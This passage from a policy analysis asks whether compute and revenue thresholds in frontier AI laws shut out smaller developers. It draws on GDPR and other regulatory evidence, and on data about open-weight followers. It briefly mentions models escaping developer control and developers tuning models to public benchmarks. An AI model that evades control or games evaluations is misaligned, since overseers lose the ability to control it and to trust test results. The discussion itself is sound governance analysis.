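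This objection is strong against the finding on apps that left. Janßen and colleagues had considered some of Google's policies but not this purge, and apps from countries such as India and Japan disappeared at about the same rate as European ones. They argue that GDPR affected developers everywhere, but a worldwide purge by Google would produce the same pattern. Kollnig and Binns's objection is weaker against the finding on new apps, because the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's policies did not apply. The decline in Apple's store began before GDPR took effect, though, and developers may have been preparing for the law or the app business may have been slowing for some other reason. The claim that GDPR removed a third of all apps is therefore unproven. It is plausible that GDPR seriously reduced the number of new apps, but the size of the effect is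 uncertain.

### Investors who stayed away

Startups can also fail to appear because nobody will fund them. *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared investment deals in European technology startups with deals in the United States and elsewhere from 2014 to 2019. After GDPR took effect, the monthly number of European deals fell by 26.1 percent relative to American ones, and first funding rounds fell by 17.8 percent. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports a reduction of 30.3 percent for ventures up to three years old and about 31 percent for those that relied most on data.

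The effect was largest in the first six months, and some of it continued into 2019. Deals with investors from outside the EU fell by 22.2 percent, compared with 12.1 percent for investors from the startup's own country. Paperwork costs a startup the same wherever its investors live, so this difference suggests that uncertainty mattered too. An investor in Berlin could find out what a German regulator was likely to do more easily than an investor in Boston could.

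This study has a better comparison group than the two on websites and apps, but it would overstate Europe's loss if some investors moved their money from Europe to America. Suppose each region had 100 deals a month and ten of them moved. Europe would then have 90 and America 110, a relative fall of 18 percent, even though Europe lost only 10 percent of its deals. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, partly account for causes other than GDPR by also comparing industries that use a lot of personal data with industries that use little. They found a 19.2 percent relative decline in European funding rounds that had American investors and no EU ones. Neither study covers the years after 2019, so they can't show whether the investors came back.

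### Firms that stay below the line

GDPR applies to firms of every size, but many other laws exempt small firms, and some firms avoid growing as a result. French companies take on many duties when they reach 50 employees, including setting up a works council and sharing profits. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that France had far more firms with 49 employees than with 50. It estimated that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour for affected firms, and that they reduced the country's output by up to 3.4 percent because productive firms stayed too small and wages did not adjust. France has since relaxed the rules, so that many of the duties begin only after a firm has had at least 50 employees for five years in a row.

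After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the United States passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which requires an outside auditor to examine a listed company's financial controls. Regulators repeatedly postponed this requirement for companies with less than $75 million in shares held by outside investors, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010. In 2009 Gao, Wu and Zimmerman found that some companies had tried to stay below the $75 million threshold. They invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reported more bad news, which helps to keep a share price down.

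SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million probably gives AI developers much less reason to stop growing. Suppose the heavier duties cost $2 million a year and a company keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales. It would need $10 million in extra sales to cover the cost, so only a company that expects revenue between $500 million and $510 million would earn more by staying below the threshold. A company of that size growing by 50 percent a year would pass through that range in about two weeks.

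Compute thresholds are easier to stay below. A developer planning to use 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP could avoid California's law by cutting its training compute by 5 percent, which would hardly change the model. Such cuts would let some developers escape the law's duties but would not make the market less competitive.

### The board that admitted nobody

The Civil Aeronautics Board was Stigler's example of control over entry. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column by Erick Erickson in The Alpena News, points out that the board never approved a new trunk airline in 40 years. A Senate subcommittee found that between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to fly scheduled domestic routes, and granted none. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas did not need the board's permission, and they often charged around half as much for a similar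 distance.

Erickson fears that a federal approval process for AI based on model size would have the same effect. He says Anthropic would pass it and startups would not, but only a startup that trains a very large model could fail it.

An applicant had to show the board that the public needed another airline, and existing airlines could argue that it did not. This test also had little to do with safety. A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, decided whether an airline was safe to fly. When Congress opened the market in 1978, dozens of new airlines started, and each still had to satisfy the safety agency. So requiring permission does not in itself keep newcomers out, but it becomes very dangerous to competition when officials may consider whether the market has room for another company, or when incumbents get a say.

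Proposals such as *Certified Safe* follow the aviation safety agency's model. Even that model may benefit large companies, since only two firms make most of the world's large airliners and certification adds to the cost of entering the market. But there would probably be few manufacturers anyway, because designing a large airliner costs many billions.

### A safety rule with a measurable benefit

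None of the GDPR studies weighs the harm to firms against the value of better privacy, which is very hard to measure, whereas injuries are easier to count. In *Accidents Will Happen?* (2004), Currie and Hotz studied how American states regulate child-care centres and found that stricter education requirements for directors reduced accidental injuries to children.

The rules also reduced the number of childcare centres. Hotz and Xiao found in 2011 that allowing one fewer infant per worker cut the number in a local market by roughly a tenth. Regulation in general closed more centres in poorer areas and raised quality more in richer ones. Currie and Hotz had already noted that, as a result, some children ended up in unregulated care, where they were more likely to get hurt.

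A fair account of a safety rule has to include the people who leave the regulated market as well as those who stay. If an AI safety rule drove a small developer out of business, some of its customers might move to a safer model, but others might download one with no safeguards. Counting only the accidents involving covered developers' models would then make the rule look better than it was.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

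GDPR applies even to a restaurant with a mailing list, while SB 53's main duties and the EU Code's safety chapter are aimed at a handful of companies. Figures such as the 26 percent fall in deals therefore don't carry over to a frontier AI law, but some of the same mechanisms could still operate on a smaller scale.

| Mechanism | Evidence from other regulations | Under frontier AI laws |
|---|---|---|
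| Fixed compliance costs | App developers reported them, but no study above measured them by firm size | Small in the United States, where small firms have light duties or none; larger in the EU, which has no revenue threshold |
| Advantage in obtaining consent | Little effect among website suppliers | None, since a developer does not need each user's consent to test a model |
| Customers dropping small suppliers | A sharp effect that mostly faded within months | Possible, even for exempt developers |
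| Investors avoiding uncertainty | Fewer deals, especially with foreign investors | Most likely for startups near a threshold |
| Holding size below a line | Clear in France and under Sarbanes–Oxley | Likelier for training compute than for revenue |
| Officials refusing permission | The Civil Aeronautics Board | Only if the law requires approval |

The third mechanism deserves the most attention because an exemption does not prevent it. A hospital choosing between two models may ask each developer for its safety framework and latest audit. A large developer has both because the law requires them, while a small, exempt developer may have neither. The exemption saves the small developer money but may lose it the contract unless it produces the documents voluntarily.

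Under GDPR, a website could be fined for what it let its suppliers do with visitors' data. A hospital in California, by contrast, does not break SB 53 if the developer of its model fails to follow its safety framework, so the hospital has less to fear from a small supplier. The EU's AI Act is closer to GDPR because a company that builds a high-risk system, such as hiring software, will have its own legal duties and need information from the underlying model's developer. That could lead cautious customers to prefer well-known suppliers.

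The EU's basic duties for general-purpose models also resemble GDPR more than SB 53 does, because they apply to many small developers. Documentation and a copyright policy cost far less than a full risk assessment, but the developers who have to produce them have less money.

A rule that binds mainly the leaders could help newcomers. In *Safety vs. Performance* (2024), a theoretical study of the market for language models, an established company faces more pressure to be safe than a new one does, so it has to give up some performance, which makes it easier for the newcomer to compete. GDPR doesn't test this idea because it imposed the same basic duties on everyone. The study also covers only whether a newcomer can enter the market, not whether it survives. Because the newcomer's advantage comes from being less careful, more competition of this kind might leave the public less safe.

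### What would show an effect in AI

The website study suggests the most practical test. Many businesses reach AI models through services that offer dozens of them and can see which ones each customer uses. If customers moved from exempt developers to covered ones soon after a law took effect, and the exempt developers' models had not become worse or more expensive by comparison, that would be good evidence that the law caused the switch. Researchers could then survey those customers to find out whether they had wanted safety documents that small developers lacked.

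To study the effect on investment, researchers could use Jin and colleagues' method and compare startups that train large models with startups that only build products on them. Both depend on general enthusiasm for AI, but the frontier laws apply only to the first group. If funding for model developers fell relative to funding for product startups after a law passed, and fell most for companies approaching a threshold, the law would be a likely cause. Training costs would complicate the comparison, because they also affect model developers much more.

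A cluster of models just under 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP would show that developers were avoiding the rules, as the French firms with 49 employees did. Outsiders would struggle to detect one because their estimates of training compute are rarely precise enough to tell 9.9 × 10²⁵ from 1.05 × 10²⁶, but regulators could ask developers for the figures.

Statistics alone will never settle the matter because the rules cover so few companies. Detailed evidence from a single company would be more informative than an average over ten. It could be a developer's proof that it abandoned a large model because of compliance, or a record of what the first company to pass $500 million in revenue spent on its framework and reports.

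Researchers also need data from before a rule takes effect. Johnson and colleagues had only one scan from before GDPR, so they had to rely on other people's data to judge the earlier trend. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and the EU's duties extend to older models that August. To measure the effects of either change, researchers need to be recording customers, prices and funding now.

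## Which developers the compute and revenue thresholds leave out

Frontier AI laws cost small developers little because the laws' thresholds exempt them, but the same thresholds also exempt some companies that are not small. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) puts the reported valuation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek at $74 billion, yet DeepSeek's largest model was trained with about a tenth of the computing needed to meet the threshold in California's SB 53. Thresholds can be based on a model's training compute, training cost or tested abilities, or on a company's revenue or research spending, and each of these leaves out different developers.

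### Measuring the model

Training compute correlates with capability, as Heim and Koessler argued, and a threshold based on it spares small firms. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators can track the resources that a large training run needs and prepare early for the advance it is likely to bring.

Training compute can be a very poor guide to a single model's capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that Metabrain, a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco, used 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵, although Aramco has never been a leading developer. DeepSeek's far more capable V4-Pro comes out just under the threshold. A developer can also stay below a threshold by leaving some of its compute out of the count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could omit much of their work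 if the rules ignored repeated computations and abandoned branches of a training run.

Training cost reflects what a developer can afford better than compute does, which is why SB 1047 combined a $100 million floor with its compute threshold. But at the price per unit of compute implied by those two thresholds, V4-Pro would have cost about $10 million, well below the floor. A cost threshold also covers a developer that overpaid for a mediocre model and misses one that spent most of its money before the final training run. Epoch AI found that final runs made up a minority of research computing costs at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A company that spent $300 million on experiments and $90 million on the final run would have fallen below SB 1047's floor if only the final run counted.

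Tested capability is the most direct measure of danger. A threshold based on it would cover a cheap model that can help someone make a pathogen and exempt an expensive one that cannot. But someone has to run the tests before anyone knows whether the law applies, and a bad test can catch a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) add in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law.

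### Measuring the company

Companies already have to record their revenue, and it is a reasonable guide to whether they can pay for compliance. A revenue threshold alone would cover a supermarket chain that fine-tunes a small model, so SB 53 combines it with a compute threshold. Some critics fear that companies will restructure to keep their revenue below $500 million, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* SB 53 makes this harder by counting affiliates' revenue.

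Revenue is a much worse guide to how many people use a model when its weights are open. 张, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, reports Epoch AI's estimate that DeepSeek receives only about 8 percent of what customers spend on its models. The rest goes to other companies that host the same weights. Z.ai also lost customers to other hosts after it published the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash in August 2026. Within 20 days, its share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models, fell from 88 to 22 percent, while total use of the model grew by 17 percent. A revenue threshold is therefore more lenient towards developers that give their weights away, even though they have the least control over how their models are used after release.

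The revenue threshold also lags behind a developer's growth. 杨 (2026) reports in *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* that the annualised revenue of the Chinese developer Moonshot rose from $300 million in June 2026 to more than $1 billion in August. SB 53's $500 million threshold applies to revenue from the previous calendar year, when Moonshot almost certainly earned less than that. Even if Moonshot had trained a model above California's compute threshold this summer, it would have had only the light duties until January 2027.

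A threshold based on research spending covers a laboratory that has rich investors but few customers. Anthropic's June plan sets this threshold at $1 billion a year. The leading developers spend far more than that. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 billion every nine days. The threshold could cover a company that spends heavily on research with little success, and miss one that spends less but has a dangerous model. A company near the threshold might also relabel some of its research as product engineering.

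### Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating companies

Ball, who has doubts about compute thresholds, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, want the law to apply to large AI companies instead of to particular models or uses. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

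One argument against compute thresholds, based on the first reasoning models, is that training compute has become a worse proxy for danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small version of one of these models, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet it would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047.

Compute is also getting harder to count. A training run may fail and restart from a saved copy, and lawmakers have to decide whether the lost work counts. A similar question arises when another model produced the training data. A covered model might also design a more efficient successor that falls below the threshold. States could treat these cases differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

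Ball and Ramakrishnan's third argument is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. It might own a powerful agent that lacks knowledge of pathogens and a weaker model that has it, which together could be more dangerous than either alone. They compare AI companies with banks, where a failure of internal controls can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a medicine seldom becomes more dangerous after it goes on sale, so regulators can approve it as a product.

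Regulating the company would also end some arguments about definitions. A covered developer could regularly report any major new abilities it had found, whatever it called its models. OpenAI's view that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model would then not have mattered.

Ball and Ramakrishnan address the objection that a company might split its spending among several subsidiaries. They reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and that there are so few leading developers that an attempt would be obvious. Their answer is persuasive for subsidiaries, but less so for the line between research and ordinary engineering.

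The other objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. A second company-based rule might cover a few such companies. If there were many, governments might consider restricting who could possess powerful models, but such restrictions would threaten personal liberty and might not work. They recommend spending heavily on protecting critical infrastructure.

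Newsom's experts and the trade groups that wanted changes to SB 53 raised the same objection. How strong it is depends on the danger. A model that escapes its developer's control, or automates its developer's research, is most likely to appear first at a company with an enormous budget. But a model that can help with biological weapons is just as dangerous when a smaller company reproduces it a year later. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is therefore well suited to loss of control and automated research, but poorly suited to biological weapons.

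They also accept mixed designs, such as a compute threshold that triggers duties for the whole company, as a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 and Anthropic's plan are both mixed designs.

### Eight developers under four sets of rules

The table below applies the rules to eight developers. It groups California's SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act because legislators rewrote RAISE to follow SB 53's approach. It covers only the laws' main duties, which apply to developers that meet both thresholds, 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue. Anthropic's plan sets its thresholds at 10²⁵ FLOP and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. A question mark means the published figures leave real doubt.

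| Developer | Largest estimated training run (FLOP) | AI revenue, annualised, autumn 2026 | SB 53 and RAISE | EU line of 10²⁵ | Anthropic's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6.4 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4.5) | About $40 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | 4.6 × 10²⁶ (Grok-3) | No figure, but X's sales count in California | Yes | Yes | Yes? |
| Meta | 5.2 × 10²⁵ (Llama 4 Behemoth, unfinished) | No separate figure | Yes? | Yes | Yes |
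| Mistral | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (Mistral Large 2) | No figure | No? | Yes | ? |
| Z.ai | 3.6 × 10²⁵ (GLM-4-Plus) | $1.8 billion | No? | Yes? | Yes? |
| Moonshot | No estimate for Kimi K3 | About $1 billion | No? | ? | ? |
| DeepSeek | About 9.7 × 10²⁴ (V4-Pro) | $500 million to $1 billion | No | ? | ? |
| Thinking Machines | No estimate | No figure | No? | ? | ? |

The compute estimates for the first five companies come from Epoch AI's list, which stops in mid-2025. Based on that list, OpenAI would not have reached California's threshold, but it has since trained newer models. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, the company replied that it had complied and did not argue that the law didn't apply to it. Brookings counts Meta among the companies covered, but it also says that no current model exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, which conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate that Grok-3 used more than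 four times that much.

Epoch AI inferred the training compute of Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus from test scores. When it checked this method on models whose training compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would still leave GLM-4-Plus above the EU's compute threshold, but a larger one might not.

DeepSeek is close to both the EU's compute threshold and Anthropic's revenue threshold. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 3 percent below the EU threshold. That excludes the later training that turns a raw model into a useful one. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry estimates that this takes 10 to 20 percent of the total at leading companies. If it took 10 percent at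 DeepSeek, the total would be about 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the threshold. The research firm Rhodium Group estimates DeepSeek's revenue at $500 million, exactly Anthropic's threshold, while Epoch AI's estimate is about twice that.

The estimate for Moonshot is rougher. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that uses 16 of its 896 "experts", or specialised parts, at a time. If the same share of all its parameters is active, it uses about 50 billion for each token. K3 would then pass the EU threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens, but would need 330 trillion to pass California's, ten times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Even if twice as many parameters were active, K3 would need five times as many tokens as V4-Pro did to pass California's threshold. K3 is therefore probably near the EU threshold and well below California's.

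A revenue threshold misses companies like Thinking Machines, an American AI company that raised about $2 billion in 2025. If it trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP before it had many customers, it would face only the light duties under SB 53. Anthropic's plan would cover the same model if the company spent $1 billion on research in a year.

California's revenue threshold may matter for only one of the four companies at the bottom of the table, Thinking Machines. The other three probably fall below the compute threshold, which exempts them whatever they earn. This is partly because American export controls limited the chips Chinese developers could buy. Moonshot's president, quoted by Fortune (2026), said the limits forced the company to concentrate on research and efficiency. As training becomes more efficient, a capable model can stay further below the threshold.

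### Why a fixed compute line stops tracking capability

Better algorithms and training data let developers reach the same capability with less computing each year. If the amount needed falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in about two years and one month. At the price implied by SB 1047, the cost would fall from $100 million to $10 million, even if chips got no cheaper. A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would then cover the first company to build the model but exempt a company that built an equally capable one two years later.

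Threefold a year is near the low end of current estimates of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* includes several estimates close to that, among them Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range from threefold to sixtyfold. The sixtyfold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looks at the models that reached each level of ability with the least computing.

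| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP to become 10²⁵ |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 years 4 months |
| 3 times | 2 years 1 month |
| 10 times | 1 year |
| 60 times | 7 months |

A newsletter from Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. It cautions against relying heavily on these numbers, because developers often keep their training compute secret and some train their models to do well on the tests researchers use to measure progress. Small developers may also gain less than the average. In one set of experiments, the advantage of a modern design over an older one grew from 6.3 times to 26 times as the training runs got larger. But those runs were billions of times smaller than the ones these laws cover, so the pattern may not hold at that scale.

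Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can be a much quicker route. DistilBERT, a small language model cited in the newsletter as an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the computing. If that ratio held for a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP, the copy would take 3 × 10²⁴ and fall below both the Californian and the European thresholds. This estimate is optimistic, because a general-purpose model is much harder to copy than DistilBERT's teacher was. More limited uses of distillation are already common. According to Fortune, Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early data for refining its own model, Inkling. Counting the teacher's computing toward the copy's total would close part of this gap, but a company that uses someone else's model often cannot know how much computing that model took.

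Developers can also add capability after the initial training. SB 53 counts a developer's later training towards the threshold, but not the computing a model uses to answer questions. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing compute threshold imposes any duty based on that use. The same model often performs better when it uses more computing on an answer, and a company can run hundreds of copies together. A regulator who knew the training compute of the model behind the attack on Hugging Face would still not have known how many copies OpenAI was running.

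The largest training runs still produce most of the abilities that nobody has seen before, so a compute threshold picks out the models that most need a first look. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the researcher Hooker's conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", which goes too far for the next few years. A threshold does become less useful for catching the second and third companies to reach the same ability.

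### More developers cross the same line

A fixed threshold also covers more models over time, because developers keep spending more. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with 61 in its slower scenario for 2030 and 528 in its faster one. These projections count models, and one large developer may account for many of them.

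A fixed threshold covers a growing number of models, even as a particular dangerous ability comes to need too little compute to reach it. These two trends call for opposite corrections. To keep covering the same ability, a legislature would have to divide the threshold by three each year, on the cautious estimate. If it wanted to cover only models as close to the frontier as before, it would have to multiply the threshold by about 4.6 each year, the rate at which Epoch AI expected the largest training runs to grow. Starting from 10²⁶, the threshold after two years would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ under the first policy and 2.1 × 10²⁷ under the second, about 190 times as high.

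Under California's revenue threshold, developers with less than $500 million in revenue will still have only light duties, even if 200 models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2030. The EU has no revenue threshold, so as more models exceed its compute threshold, more smaller companies will have full safety duties.

### What the exemptions give up

Exempting developers below the thresholds is the most effective answer to the accusation that safety rules shut out smaller competitors, but it also leaves those developers outside the minimum safety requirements. Once it becomes cheap to build a model with a dangerous ability, legislators face the same choice as under the 2023 licensing proposals, between exempting every small developer and covering every dangerous model.

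The conflict is smaller than it looks because several of the exempt companies don't need protection from compliance costs. A compliance bill of $2 million a year would be 0.4 percent of DeepSeek's revenue, even on Rhodium's lower figure, and Moonshot was raising money at a valuation of $50 billion. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models were only six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability by October 2026, and the best of them was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. California's threshold therefore gives up some safety by exempting companies that could afford to comply.

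California could correct much of this by lowering the compute threshold for the main duties to, say, 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and keeping the revenue threshold. DeepSeek would then come under the law if its yearly revenue passed $500 million, and Moonshot probably would too. The change would add no main duties for companies with less revenue. The threshold for the light duties could stay the same, so a startup training a $3 million model would not have to file reports.

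Anthropic's plan already moves in this direction with its compute threshold of 10²⁵. It would also impose duties on some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors, which gives critics a more specific reason for suspicion than Sacks had in 2025. The duties differ from a barrier to entry mainly because these competitors could easily afford them and Anthropic would have the same ones. An American agency might not be able to enforce them against a developer in China, especially once users had downloaded the weights.

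Lower thresholds would still leave out a small company with a dangerous model. Removing its exemption would make the rules a barrier to that company, as critics allege, because the full set of audits and reports could ruin it.

### Reviewing the thresholds and testing for danger

The simplest remedy is to update the thresholds regularly. The European Commission can do this without new legislation, and the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the AI Act lists more efficient algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. California would need a new statute. If that takes 18 months, the computing needed for a given ability will have fallen about fivefold at the cautious rate and about thirtyfold at Epoch AI's best guess. Anthropic proposes a yearly review by an agency, which would be faster. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could never lower the thresholds, even as a dangerous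 ability came to need less computing.

Frequent threshold changes would make it hard for startups and their investors to plan a training run a year ahead, because they need to know which rules will apply when it finishes. Each review would also give large companies another chance to lobby over who should be covered. To make planning easier, an agency could announce a lower threshold a year before it took effect and exempt models whose training had already begun, though the rules would miss some dangerous models in the meantime.

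The other remedy is a threshold based on capability. Anthropic has suggested adopting one later, and the Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI, the federal testing centre, develop a definition based on abilities relevant to the risks. The EU defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model that can help make a biological weapon could fall outside the definition once better models appear. A fixed list of dangerous abilities would avoid that, but officials would need to update it when new dangers emerged.

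Tests could also bring back the cost that exemptions remove. If a set of tests cost $200,000, it would add 2 percent to the cost of a $10 million training run but 20 percent to that of a $1 million run. A two-stage rule would limit this. Models above a low compute threshold would get a quick test, and only developers whose models showed a dangerous ability would face further duties. *Beyond Training* likewise describes compute thresholds as useful for a first screen but not for governing a model after training.

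The government could pay for the quick test, and for open-weight models it could run the test without the developer's help. If a small developer's model failed, the government could require a fix for that particular danger before release, without also requiring a yearly audit and a company-wide safety framework. An open-weight model would have to be tested before publication, so the small developer would have to wait for the result, and the agency would need enough staff to give one within days.

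## Whether fast-following developers weaken the case that rules entrench leaders

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai probably all fall below California's compute threshold, yet their models match what the leading developers were selling a few months earlier. This gives supporters of safety rules some evidence that competitors have not been locked out, because it shows that a leader's technical advantage is short-lived. But these companies have won little of the leaders' revenue, and they made most of their progress before the rules took effect or where they did not apply.

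### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found the last date on which the best model of any kind did not clearly outscore that day's best open-weight model. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on the index.

This test is generous because an open-weight model had to beat the older model in only 5 percent of the recalculations Epoch AI made from randomly resampled results. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the gap grew to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from mid-November 2025 (153.5). By the stricter test, K2.6 was about five months behind when it came out.

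CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, borrows a method from school exams. It treats models as students and tasks as questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates each model's ability (θ) and each task's difficulty (δ) from the results, then compares the release dates of models with similar ability. Using this method, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April, was about as capable as GPT-5 and therefore about eight months behind. On CAISI's scale, where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success, V4 Pro scored 800 and the newest OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

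DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, V4 Pro scored 74 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, they scored 44 and 78 percent. Developers can tune a model to a public test, but not to one they have never seen. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the gap may be too low for this reason, and because leading companies do not release all their best models.

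Later tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, found a smaller gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it comparable to a December 2025 model overall and to a February 2026 model in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, tested only hacking, partly by having models attack simulated company networks. The latest figure, for October, comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings.

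| Who measured, and when | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight and best closed models, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
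| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The gap between leading developers and fast followers has fluctuated since 2024. *How far behind are open models* found it smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek's best-known model trailed OpenAI's by about 10 points in December 2024 and by 7 a year later. DeepSeek gained 13 points over that year, while OpenAI gained 11.

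### Good models and paying customers

R1 came out when the gap was at its smallest, yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but CAISI found something similar with Kimi K2 Thinking, which had few downloads even though it was the most capable Chinese model when Moonshot released it in November 2025. By August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues thought the newest open-weight models could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue.

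The leaders still earn most of the revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue was at least $40 billion in the autumn, so it and Anthropic together were earning more than $105 billion a year. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek together were earning $3.3 billion to $3.8 billion, between 3 and 4 percent as much. The common claim that two companies dominate revenue from AI models is therefore right for this comparison, but it is harder to check for the whole market because Google's revenue from models is difficult to separate from its cloud and search business.

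Developers' revenue understates the competition from their open-weight models, because other companies also host them. If DeepSeek earns $1 billion a year and that is only 8 percent of spending on its models, as Epoch AI estimates, customers spend about $12 billion on them. Use by companies that run the weights on their own machines doesn't appear in any sales figures. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published an investigation of how American companies, including the short-term rental company Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Cursor, use Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that such models are already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use is hard to track.

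Prices are another sign of whether the leaders have shut out competition. UK AISI compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2 on tasks that both models always solved, and calculated that at advertised prices each task cost $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost 28 cents. But a customer can also find a cheap American model. When CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of roughly equal ability, V4 Pro ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive across seven tests.

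OpenAI was already selling last year's level of ability at close to DeepSeek's price. Competition from open-weight models or OpenAI's own falling costs could explain that. Either way, it is hard to charge a high price for an ability that others will give away in six months. The leaders earn money from the newest abilities, which followers do not yet have, and from customers who prefer to stay with a supplier they know.

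### What the followers' success says about the rules

Most of this catching up happened before any frontier safety law could have prevented it. The EU's duties began in August 2025, without fines for another year, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Epoch AI's first estimate, a three-month gap, covers a period that ended in October 2025. Epoch AI also found that Chinese developers had trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

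The rules still do not bind these followers much, so their success does not show that a developer could catch up while meeting SB 53's main duties. It does support the narrower claim that a law with high thresholds leaves room for competitors. Mistral, which must follow the EU's safety rules, and the next American startup to pass both of California's thresholds would be more useful cases.

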